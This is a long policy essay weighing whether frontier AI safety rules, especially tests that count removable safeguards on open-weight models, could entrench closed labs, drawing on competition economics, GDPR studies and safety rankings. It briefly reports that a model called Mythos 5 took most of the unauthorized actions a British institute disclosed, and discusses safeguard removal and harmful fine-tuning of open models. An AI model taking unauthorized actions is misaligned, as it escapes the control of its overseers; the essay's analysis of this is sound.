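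A duty to protect weights from theft makes little sense once the developer has released them publicly. Google's 2026 paper avoids the problem by referring to "unreleased" weights. OpenAI's June blueprint also includes security requirements for weights, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Congress would need to write an exception for released weights into any law based on that blueprint.

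OpenAI gave an example of how keeping weights private can help a developer monitor users and cut them off. It had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would never have seen them. Cloud companies that host open models could take over some of this monitoring, but a capable attacker would avoid them.

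Hassabis wants labs to work with his proposed standards body on critical flaws found after release. Google can change Gemini quickly. Meta can publish a corrected Llama, but an attacker will prefer the uncorrected version.

Anthropic could take Fable 5 off the market in June because it controlled every copy, but no order could have recalled Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Lawmakers can account for this by limiting shutdown duties to copies the developer controls, as California's did in SB 1047. They could also require hosting platforms to remove a model, which would slow its spread among law-abiding users more than among criminals.

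Rules that weigh a model's safeguards can also restrict open-weight models more than identical closed ones. Under the fullest version of Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose two companies have identical models that can help with 40 of 100 dangerous test tasks, and each adds a filter that blocks 95% of those answers. The closed model would still give two dangerous answers, but users of the open-weight model can remove the filter, so a careful evaluator would count all 40. Under a rule that allowed up to five, only the closed model could be released.

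This would not be favoritism if the open model is more dangerous. Anthropic also proposed that the agency hold models of equal capability to the same standards and let developers challenge its decisions in court. But the rule would still reward Anthropic's business model, and an open-weight developer could comply only by making its model less capable, finding safeguards that users can't remove, or keeping the weights private.

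OpenAI's blueprint is less strict on open-weight models because it includes no veto. Hassabis's plan would eventually be stricter because every frontier model would have to pass.

### How much danger open weights add

The case for such a rule depends on marginal risk, the danger a downloadable model adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other free models. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds almost no risk if any textbook explains it equally well.

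In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat, estimates the risk without open models, lists the existing defenses, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. The team applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found that the research was not yet good enough to establish the marginal risk in most cases.

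The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, reached a similar conclusion in July 2024. In its *Recommendations*, the agency found too little evidence to restrict open weights then or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended collecting evidence and acting if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It warned that limits on access would place "substantial burdens" on open-weight developers and their users. It also acknowledged the argument that restrictions would make it harder to design biological weapons and harder for hostile countries to build on American models.

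NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open one matching it. A restriction works best during this period, because nobody can recall the ability afterward. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and Kimi K3 suggests that the gap has stayed small. With a three-month runway, an agency that needed six months to write a rule after seeing a dangerous closed model would finish about three months after an open model had matched it.

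The evidence on safeguards is more mixed. Before publishing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years, in August 2025, OpenAI trained them to be as harmful as it could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the altered models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, but slightly better than existing open models at some biology tasks. The test is a good way to measure added risk, although OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result is weak evidence about a model as strong as Kimi K3.

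Also in August 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried leaving dangerous biology out of the training data from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025) they reported that their models withstood more than ten times as much harmful retraining as models with earlier safeguards, and lost no measured ability in other subjects. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The method should work less well for hacking, since a model needs much the same knowledge to repair software as to attack it.

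Amodei cited newer work by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a promising route to safer open weights. If any of these methods works in large models, open-weight developers could pass a strict test without making their models less useful. Anthropic's involvement in the research is mild evidence against the charge that it wants open models to fail.

The companies also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The July letter argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers can find flaws that a closed lab would miss. Amodei replied that the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might produce a virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter is more persuasive on cybersecurity, where a company can repair a flaw within days of its discovery,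 and Amodei is more persuasive on biology.

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that today's dangerous cyber capabilities, along with graver biological and nuclear ones, could be in open models within 18 months. He heads a lab that sells closed models, but he said the labs' own future models would be dangerous too.

Comparing a new model with what is already available can mislead regulators if they do it one release at a time, because ten models that each add a little danger could together add a great deal. The comparison also weakens the case for purely American rules. If Moonshot has already published a model with a dangerous ability, stopping Meta from publishing one with the same ability deprives Meta of a product and protects almost nobody. Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought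 China might cooperate on the risk of biological weapons. However, Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that President Xi Jinping was signaling continued support for open-source AI.

### Who would pay for the lost competition

Free open-weight models limit what closed labs can charge. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought the industry would welcome. Axios reported that businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices, so the pressure has not yet hurt the company much.

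Anthropic still has a lot at stake. If strong free models would otherwise take 5% of its reported $65 billion in annual revenue (an illustrative share), removing them would be worth $3.25 billion a year, enough to pay for a great many safety tests. Google and OpenAI would gain in the same way, so signing the letter went slightly against their short-term interest, even if it took little effort.

Startups would lose the most relative to their size. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 startups, calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". He was describing a ban on open models generally, which Anthropic also opposes. Lehane wrote that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. A rule limited to the frontier would leave those models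 available but remove the few free ones good enough to replace Claude or GPT for difficult work, which most threaten the closed labs' prices.

Some customers need control more than a low price. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data analysis, regulated work and authorized security testing among the legitimate uses of open models. It finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks restrictions may favor large AI companies. Governments that share Gomez's worry about relying on a few providers can run an open model themselves. Researchers who study how models work internally also need the weights, and a closed lab decides how much access to give them.

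### Cost check

| | Tests that count safeguards | Duties to monitor users or withdraw a model | A ban on publishing frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of the most capable models, open or closed | The same, unless the law excludes copies outside the developer's control | Developers that publish models near the frontier, today mainly Chinese labs and possibly Meta |
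| What is the added cost? | Testing for both; for open models, possibly the loss of the release | Little for closed labs, which already do this; impossible for open-weight developers after release | None for Anthropic, and little for OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models private |
| How does it vary with size? | Depends more on how a company releases its models than on its size | The same | Heaviest for companies that have no paid service to fall back on |
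| Who gains if a rival slows or leaves? | Closed labs, unless open models gain safeguards that last | Closed labs | Closed labs, and foreign developers that ignore the ban |

Anthropic has not asked for a ban on open-weight models, and its proposed tests would bind its own models. But the tests would be much harder for a frontier open-weight model to pass, and a failure would remove a competitor that Anthropic has good commercial reason to fear. The added danger of open weights may justify that result for biological weapons, but the evidence so far does not support it for every powerful open model. Legislators could reduce the unfairness by limiting post-release duties to copies the developer controls, and by letting an open model pass if its safeguards survive realistic attempts to remove them.

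## How a rule that binds its proposer can still protect it

Anthropic's proposed tests would apply to Claude as well as to open models, and Amodei defends the company partly by saying that its proposals slow the leading developers. Altman made much the same argument to senators about licenses in 2023. These answers show that the proposer would bear some burden, but not that it would lose overall, because a rule can also affect how many competitors a company has and what it can charge.

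*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a company gains from a measure that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'. It compares such measures with predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts its prices to drive out a smaller one. The predator loses money first and may never recover it, while a company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if no rival leaves the market. The paper notes that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wanted it.

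### When paying for a rule is profitable

Their model has a leader that sets the price and many small rivals that accept it. If a rule makes each additional unit more expensive for the rivals to supply, they sell less at any given price. The leader can then charge more for the same output. Its profit is its output multiplied by the difference between price and average cost, so if its output stays the same:

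change in profit = output × (rise in price − rise in own average cost)

The leader gains whenever the price rises by more than its average cost does. The gain may be larger than the formula implies, because the leader could adjust its output to earn more.

The rise in price depends on the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of supplying one more unit, and on how buyers and sellers react:

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + E)

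E is the price sensitivity of demand divided by the product of the rivals' market share and the price sensitivity of their supply. Price sensitivity here means the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%.

As an invented example, suppose a leader has 60% of a market and sells 100 million units a year at $10 each. A rule adds 20 cents to the leader's average cost and $1 to its rivals' marginal cost. For each 1% rise in price, customers buy 1% less and rivals supply 2.5% more. E is then 1 ÷ (0.4 × 2.5), or 1, and the price rises by 50 cents. The leader spends $20 million on compliance and collects an extra $50 million from customers, for a net gain of $30 million.

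| Case | Rise in price | Change in the leader's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $0.50 | +$30 million |
| Customers are five times as sensitive to price | $0.17 | −$3 million |
| The rule adds $1 to the leader's average cost too | $0.50 | −$50 million |
| The rivals are exempt | 0 | −$20 million |

The example assumes rivals too small to influence the price, but OpenAI and Google are large, and either could respond to a price rise by undercutting Anthropic. The formula is therefore more useful for considering which rules could be profitable than for predicting how much a developer would earn.

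Salop and Scheffman found that a measure that raises every company's costs equally can still increase profits across an industry, but only if barriers keep newcomers out, marginal costs rise by more than average costs, and customers keep buying. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), they extended the analysis to regulation and found the effects on others less certain. Under some conditions the price falls, and under others rivals' profits rise.

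An AI developer's gain from a rule that weakened competition would be hard to see in its prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling five- to tenfold a year. The rule would probably make prices fall a little more slowly, and nobody can observe how fast they would have fallen without it.

Most AI safety rules also differ from the example in that they impose a fixed cost. A yearly audit costs the same whether a developer answers a million requests or a billion. It doesn't raise the cost of answering one more, so it gives rivals no direct reason to sell less. A fixed cost helps the leader only if it leads a competitor to leave the market or stay out, or if the rule also delays a competitor's products or makes customers avoid them.

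### Five ways to lose competitors

Fixed costs are hardest on the company with the fewest sales, as in the opening example, and a company that already makes little profit might close.

A regulatory threshold can discourage companies from growing past it. Suppose a developer with $499 million in revenue keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar as profit. If compliance costs $10 million a year above $500 million, the developer must reach about $549 million in revenue to recover its earlier profit. A developer that doubles its revenue every year gets there in about seven weeks, but one that grows by 5% a year needs almost two years, and its owners might prefer to sell to an incumbent.

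Delay can force a start-up with little cash to raise more money before it has anything to sell, probably on worse terms.

Customers may also prefer a supplier that an approved evaluator has examined, even when the law exempts smaller competitors. This preference may be sensible if evaluations identify safer models, but it protects incumbents unfairly when a certificate mostly shows that a company could afford one.

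The fifth effect is on investors, who may care more about the chance of a refusal than about the cost of compliance. Suppose a new lab needs $1 billion and investors expect it to be worth $1.1 billion. A $10 million compliance cost leaves an expected gain of $90 million. But if there is a 10% chance that the government refuses to let the lab sell its model, and a refusal would make the lab worthless, the lab's expected value falls to $990 million. Investors would expect a loss and decline to invest.

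### What happened under Europe's data-protection law

Some of these effects are measurable in other industries. The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. It applies to companies of any size, based anywhere, that process the personal data of EU residents, and it allows fines on large companies of up to 4% of their global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. They scanned 27,303 popular sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. One week after enforcement began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

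The sites tended to keep the biggest vendors. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index rose 17% across all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% in advertising. Sites that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a competitor and dropped one of the two kept Google 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

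By the end of 2018 overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. The later figures are less reliable, because the researchers had no unaffected group of sites for comparison and the use of vendors had been growing anyway. The early drop is more convincing, since about three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. The study had no price data, so it can show that Google and Facebook gained market share but not that they met Salop and Scheffman's condition.

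Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may favor large vendors because they offer better products or better compliance, which reduces the website's own legal risk. The state frontier laws impose duties on the developer, so a business that uses Claude doesn't break them when Anthropic does. Business customers therefore have less reason than websites to favor large vendors, unless insurers or government buyers start to demand certified models.

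If an AI company did leave, however, concentration could rise much more. Five equal companies have an index of 2,000 and four have an index of 2,500, so one departure would add 500 points, twenty times the increase among the web vendors.

The evidence on mobile apps is more dramatic and more disputed. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR and found that the number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2%. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

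The new apps that never appeared probably mattered more to users than the apps that left, which had few users. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within about a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers evidently couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law discouraged future successes along with the failures. Using a model of the market, the team estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy.

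A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and left out an important variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that apps unaffected by the law were hard to find. They also showed that entry into Apple's store fell by about half. A change in Google's own policies is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in new apps, but this finding doesn't rule it out as a cause of the exits.

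The exits are a poor guide to frontier AI. A lawyer's bill may be enough to make a lone developer remove an app that earns almost nothing, but a company that has spent billions on a model won't withdraw it over the price of an audit. The result on entry is more relevant, because investors can't reliably predict which young lab will succeed either. A rule that deterred half of new labs would probably keep out some future leaders. To deter that many, though, the rule would have to be expensive compared with the cost of starting a lab, as the GDPR was compared with the cost of making a small app.

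Johnson and colleagues also cite research finding that the GDPR coincided with lower venture investment in EU technology firms. This fits the concern about investors, although the fall may have had other causes.

### Exempting small companies

Exempting the rivals solves this problem in the numerical example. When they don't have to comply, the leader can't raise its price and loses $20 million. A developer that proposes a generous exemption therefore gives up most of what it could gain from challengers' compliance costs, though it could still gain from the costs of its covered peers or from customers who want a certified supplier.

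The exemption may cover fewer companies over time if it depends on a fixed amount of computation. As chips improve, smaller companies can afford a training run above the threshold. More efficient training methods initially have the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same capability with less computation and stay below the threshold. Epoch AI's best guess in February 2026 was that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure.

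The table applies Epoch's tenfold estimate to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026. It also uses two invented figures, a cost of $10 million for a 10^25 FLOP run in 2026 and a 30% annual fall in the price of computation.

| Year | Cost of a run at 10^25 FLOP | Computation needed to match the 2026 model | Cost of that computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 million | 10^26 FLOP | $100 million |
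| 2027 | $7 million | 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| 2028 | $4.9 million | 10^24 FLOP | about $0.5 million |

By 2028, crossing the threshold would cost a company half as much, and another company could match the 2026 model with a tenth of the computation the threshold allows. If the 2026 model was dangerous, legislators would have good reason to lower the threshold, and the rule would then cover much smaller companies. But Epoch's estimate is very uncertain, and some of the improvement comes from better data, including the outputs of stronger models.

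Developers have also used efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run it lists, for Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the lower of the two usual thresholds.

Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, more than the roughly eighteen that CSIS's estimates implied. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Another projection from Epoch AI put the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at about 30 by the start of 2027. That looks high next to the three CSIS found in May 2026, though CSIS probably missed some. There would be fewer covered companies than models, because the largest labs each train several.

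Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate companies according to their size rather than the computation used to train their models. They give the example of a law covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that training computation is hard to define, since a law must specify whether to count failed runs and the computation used to generate training data. Companies could also design models to stay just below a computation threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, for instance, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

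A spending test exempts small companies for as long as they stay small, however cheap computation becomes. The financial limits in Anthropic's framework have the same effect, because the framework covers a developer only if it meets one of them as well as the compute threshold. But such tests can exempt a small company with a dangerous model, and financial limits can become outdated too.

In January 2025, $500 million was half of Anthropic's annual revenue rate. By August 2026, it was less than 1% of Anthropic's reported $65 billion rate. OpenAI's rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). If the revenue threshold stays at $500 million while the leaders grow this fast, it will increasingly cover companies much smaller than the leaders. Lawmakers could instead set the threshold at a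 share of the largest developer's revenue. At 5%, it would now be $3.25 billion, which would protect challengers but also exempt some large companies.

Regular reviews could correct either kind of threshold. But Khan warns that the freedom to revise standards gives the companies with the most technical expertise, usually incumbents, a constant opportunity to influence them. She recommends consulting the public and giving reasons for each change, which would let challengers object. Even a fair review leaves challengers with some uncertainty, since a lab may need years to build a product and can't know where the threshold will be when it finishes. A formula written into the law would be easier to plan around.

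### Compliance compared with the cost of training

Thresholds matter less if compliance is cheap compared with a developer's other costs. There are no reliable figures for the cost of compliance, but the cost of computing gives a sense of scale. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI gives a figure for Anthropic's training in 2025, and its *Our latest work* gives a more recent one for all of Anthropic's computing. The table's last column assumes that compliance costs $10 million a year.

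| Developer and period | Yearly spending | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion on computing for research and development | 0.2% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion on training models | 0.24% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026, annualized | Nearly $40 billion on all computing and infrastructure | about 0.025% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million on computing for research and development | 4.6% |
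| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million on computing for research and development | 7.1% |

Compliance would add little to the costs of a company trying to match Anthropic's current spending. Even $100 million a year would be only 0.25% of Anthropic's computing bill. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest labs are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Any challenger that can raise such sums can pay for audits, and for the rest, lack of funding is a much bigger obstacle than regulation. This is a strong reply to the claim that paperwork keeps competitors away from the frontier.

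The reply is weaker for developers that spend little to follow the leaders. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor that learns what works from frontier developers could copy their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their estimates imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on the final training runs of its released models and MiniMax about $32 million. A $10 million compliance cost would have increased either amount by roughly a third. Both companies spent far less on computing than Anthropic's $1 billion limit, so such an exemption would probably protect the developers for which compliance costs are largest relative to their spending.

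A low compliance cost also means the leader needs very little in return. If a rule cost Anthropic $100 million a year, the company could recover that with prices only 0.15% higher than they would otherwise have been, assuming sales stayed the same. An audit that every serious competitor can afford is unlikely to raise prices even that much, but keeping one strong competitor off the market for several months could easily do so. The power to delay or block a model therefore deserves much closer scrutiny than the cost of paperwork, even when the proposer is subject to that power too.

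## When the check misleads: riskier rivals, idle proposals and wrong baselines

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, and a rule that costs its rivals more is just as easy to misjudge. If a rule requires safety tests, a developer that has skipped them for years will face a larger added cost than one that has always run them. Under the cost check, this counts as a heavier burden on the rival, but the rival may only be paying for work it should have done already.

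Without a common standard, a lab that invests more in safety can lose customers to rivals because it releases its models later, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. A common standard removes that disadvantage. The careful lab then gains because its rivals' costs have risen, much as in Salop and Scheffman's model, but the public may gain too.

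### Comparing cost with risk

If cost should follow risk, each company's share of a rule's cost should roughly match its share of the expected harm (the probability of a harm multiplied by its size). Market share is a reasonable proxy for a company's share of the harm from dangers such as fraud, which probably grows with the number of users. It is a poor proxy for a biological attack, which might need only one user.

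Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs three developers $100 million a year in total.

| Developer | Share of the market | Share of the risk | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Peer | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Challenger | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Judged by market share, the challenger pays three times what it should, but judged by risk, it pays only three-quarters of its share and the leader pays a third too much. This conclusion depends on the risk estimate. If the challenger posed 20% of the risk, it would be paying one and a half times its share. The rule must also reduce the danger, because the danger of the challenger's model doesn't justify a fee that leaves the model just as dangerous.

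### Which developers are riskier?

The best-known comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven reviewers graded nine developers using 37 indicators. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where 4 is an A. Three companies failed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists xAI at 0.65 and DeepSeek at 0.47, and the French developer Mistral came last.

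These grades help justify one uneven burden. California's SB 53 probably required more new work from xAI than from the other American labs, and the index reports no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. The grades don't justify sorting developers by nationality, since the three companies that failed came from three continents and Alibaba ranked above xAI. The Independent reported that Chinese companies received the lowest grades in the December 2025 edition. By July, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh and Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A law that required particular practices would keep up with such changes, unlike one that named countries or companies, which could be out of date within a year.

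The index measures how carefully a company behaves, which is only part of the risk. A score of 0.65 does not mean xAI is four times as dangerous as Anthropic. The harm also depends on what a model can do and who can get it, so carelessness with a weaker model should usually do less damage than the same carelessness at the frontier. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models furthest behind in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. That evaluation also found them weaker on security, which adds to the risk.

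A risky model may have few users, though this is less reassuring for attacks that need only one person. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face a month after its release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. But in a test of cyber skills, CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, outperformed the model that had led all open-weight models in June. One release can therefore change a developer's share of the risk faster than a legislature can revise a law.

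Anthropic, the lab with the highest safety grade, also builds some of the most capable models, and its Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions that the British institute disclosed. That count isn't adjusted for how much each model was tested, but it is a reason not to assume that the company proposing a rule accounts for little of the risk.

### Who does the rating?

Companies that want a rule often supply the evidence that their rivals are dangerous. Anthropic's filing asking for tighter chip controls also reported that R1 would answer questions about biological weapons. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic chose which test to run and which competitor to run it on.

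The Future of Life Institute is more independent. It gave Anthropic only a C+, and its reviewers criticized the company for weakening its pause pledge and for its military work. However, the institute campaigns for strict AI rules, and one reviewer founded the advocacy group Encode. Companies also score higher on the index for disclosure and published safety frameworks, which Anthropic adopted early and wants the law to require. Some of the evidence came from the companies' own answers to a survey. Each reviewer decided how to weight the evidence, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether different weights would change the ranking.

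CAISI has no obvious reason to prefer one American lab to another, but it works with five of them and is part of a government that is competing with China. Its finding that DeepSeek lags is good publicity for American models, though it also weakens the argument that Chinese models are the most dangerous.

Better evidence would come from testers whom no lab pays, running the same tests on every developer's models in the form an attacker could obtain. For an open-weight model, that means without its safeguards. Incident reports would need to show how often something goes wrong for a given amount of use. Someone would then have to estimate harm from the results, since grades and benchmark scores don't measure it. Until that exists, the published comparisons can support a rough claim, such as that xAI should do more than it does, but they can't settle whether a challenger should bear 20% or 30%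 of a rule's cost.

### Proposals that may never pass

A company can ask for a costly rule without much risk if it doubts that the rule will pass. Suppose a speed limit would cost a lab $1 billion a year but has a 2% chance of becoming law. The expected cost is $20 million a year, and the lab might gain more than that in goodwill. Suppose the lab also seeks an amendment that would save it $100 million a year and has a 60% chance of passing. The expected saving is $60 million a year, so the lab's letter about the amendment is probably a better guide to what it wants than its support for the speed limit.

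Amodei's own speed limit could be a proposal of this kind. The day after Amodei's November essay, Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had been received coldly outside Anthropic. This doesn't show that Amodei expected to fail. Six weeks earlier, Hashim had thought the opportunity for AI legislation was "wide open".

Political scientists have long argued over how to tell what businesses really want from a law, and Hacker and Pierson warned in *Business Power and Social Policy* that researchers often get this wrong. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, uses the example of Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans that Congress passed in 1965. In 1960, doctors and business groups had backed a small program for the poor, hoping to reduce demand for a larger one. After the 1964 election made some version of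 Medicare almost certain, its opponents promoted narrower alternatives. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote in a letter that industry could strongly support one of these, which later became part of Medicare. Broockman concludes from other records that the association never wanted Medicare, even though the letter appears to support it.

Business groups in 1965 exaggerated their support for a modest plan because a law was coming. The usual suspicion about AI companies is that they exaggerate their support for a strict plan because no law is coming. Broockman mentions a similar case in a footnote, in which politicians and groups take positions to satisfy people watching them, such as voters or members. An AI company might want to satisfy its safety-minded employees and customers.

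Broockman's remedy works in both situations. He compares what people say at different times and to different audiences, particularly as a law becomes more likely to pass. OpenAI does badly on this test. It asked for a license in 2023, when there was no bill to create one, and opposed the milder SB 1047 when that bill was close to passing. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It supports the Massachusetts reviews, which could still become law. But the draft bill it gave congressional offices had no limits on the pace of development, although Amodei was publicly calling for them by September.

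Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that the pacing ideas were too new to write into legislation. Mowshowitz replied that people take a circulated bill to be what its sponsor is asking for. Cimino's explanation is reasonable for an idea only weeks old, but it will be less convincing if Anthropic offers Congress another draft that lacks a waiting period.

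Other records are useful but less precise. Federal lobbying reports name the bills a company worked on but usually not the changes it sought. Letters about amendments supply some of that detail, as Anthropic's list of requests on SB 1047 did. Campaign donations show that a company cares about the subject. Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that a second gift of $20 million in late July had doubled Anthropic's donations to Public First Action. That group gave $3 million to a committee backing Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his primary. The gifts are good evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation, but they don't show which duties it would accept.

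### Compared with which law?

A bill can raise or lower a developer's costs, depending on what it replaces. Suppose a federal bill would cost every covered developer $8 million a year and displace state laws that now cost a large developer $5 million. Without the bill, the states might adopt stricter laws that would cost that developer $20 million. The federal bill would also cover a start-up that the state laws exempt.

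| Compared with | Large developer | Start-up exempt from the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| No law at all | $8 million more | $8 million more |
| The state laws now in force | $3 million more | $8 million more |
| The stricter state laws | $12 million less | $8 million more |

The large developer should expect to save money if it thinks the chance of stricter state laws is above 20%, while the start-up loses in every case. A company that says "this bill adds to our costs" and a critic who says "this bill lets them off" may therefore both be correct, but both leave out the effect on the start-up.

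The right baseline depends on the question. To judge whether Anthropic's October draft would have lightened Anthropic's own obligations, one should compare it with what would probably have happened without it. Hashim argued that since the summer, AI incidents and warnings from employees had made stronger state laws imminent. A draft that might have looked strict in June was therefore weaker by comparison in October. To judge whether the draft would have made a dangerous model easier to stop, one should compare it with the powers that courts and agencies already have. Nathan Calvin of Encode made that comparison when he argued that the draft would make such a model harder to stop.

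The cost check uses a company's present practice as its baseline, so it can understate a law's burden on the leading companies if their practice would otherwise get worse. The July index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. If a lab now spends $8 million a year on safety work and would otherwise cut that to $3 million, a law requiring $8 million costs it nothing extra today but $5 million a year once it would have made the cut.

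### What a rival's burden says about motive

Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." A company may get this benefit without having sought it. If it sincerely believes in its own safety methods, it will want other companies to use them, and those companies will have more to change. It might therefore propose the same rule as a company that wants to hurt its rivals.

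Proposing a rule that costs rivals more is weak evidence that a company is predatory, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose a sincere company proposes such a rule 70% of the time and a predatory one 90% of the time. An observer who starts at 50% should raise the chance that the company is predatory only to 56%. Opposing an exemption that would help rivals without making anyone less safe would be much stronger evidence. If predatory companies did that 60% of the time and sincere ones 10%, the chance would rise from 50% to 86%. Anthropic did the opposite with SB 53, endorsing a law with a wider exemption than it had suggested. That counts somewhat in its favor, although developers with less than $500 million in revenue are not its main competitors.

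Inferring a company's motive from how it benefits also assumes that the company knows its own interest. To know that, an AI developer would have to predict its rivals' costs, its own growth and the price of computation. Anthropic has grown so fast since the start of 2025 that few people could have said then which side of a revenue threshold would suit it best.

People within a company don't always want the same thing, either. Peter Swenson's *Misrepresented Interests* disputes the Medicare history described above, arguing that the official positions of national business groups hid deep divisions among businesses, many of which supported moderate reform. Chapin (2019) agrees that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. AI companies are probably divided too. Their employees signed the open letter on pacing, their investors want growth, and their lobbyists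 want a bill that can pass. Amodei says he had not read the draft his policy team sent to Congress. If so, the draft is much stronger evidence of what the team thought useful than of what he wanted.

In *AI safety and regulatory capture*, Metcalf (2025) makes a philosophical case for caution. He describes capture as powerful organizations using regulation "to unjustly enrich themselves", and argues that AI safety has enormous potential for it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) summarizes his reasons as rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and the concentration of resources in a few companies. AI has all three, but they could also produce rules that are too weak, which is what most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. Thomas starts from similar problems and concludes that the industry should write binding rules under government supervision. Metcalf's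 argument is a good reason to examine every proposal closely, including proposals to do nothing, but it isn't evidence that a particular rule results from capture.

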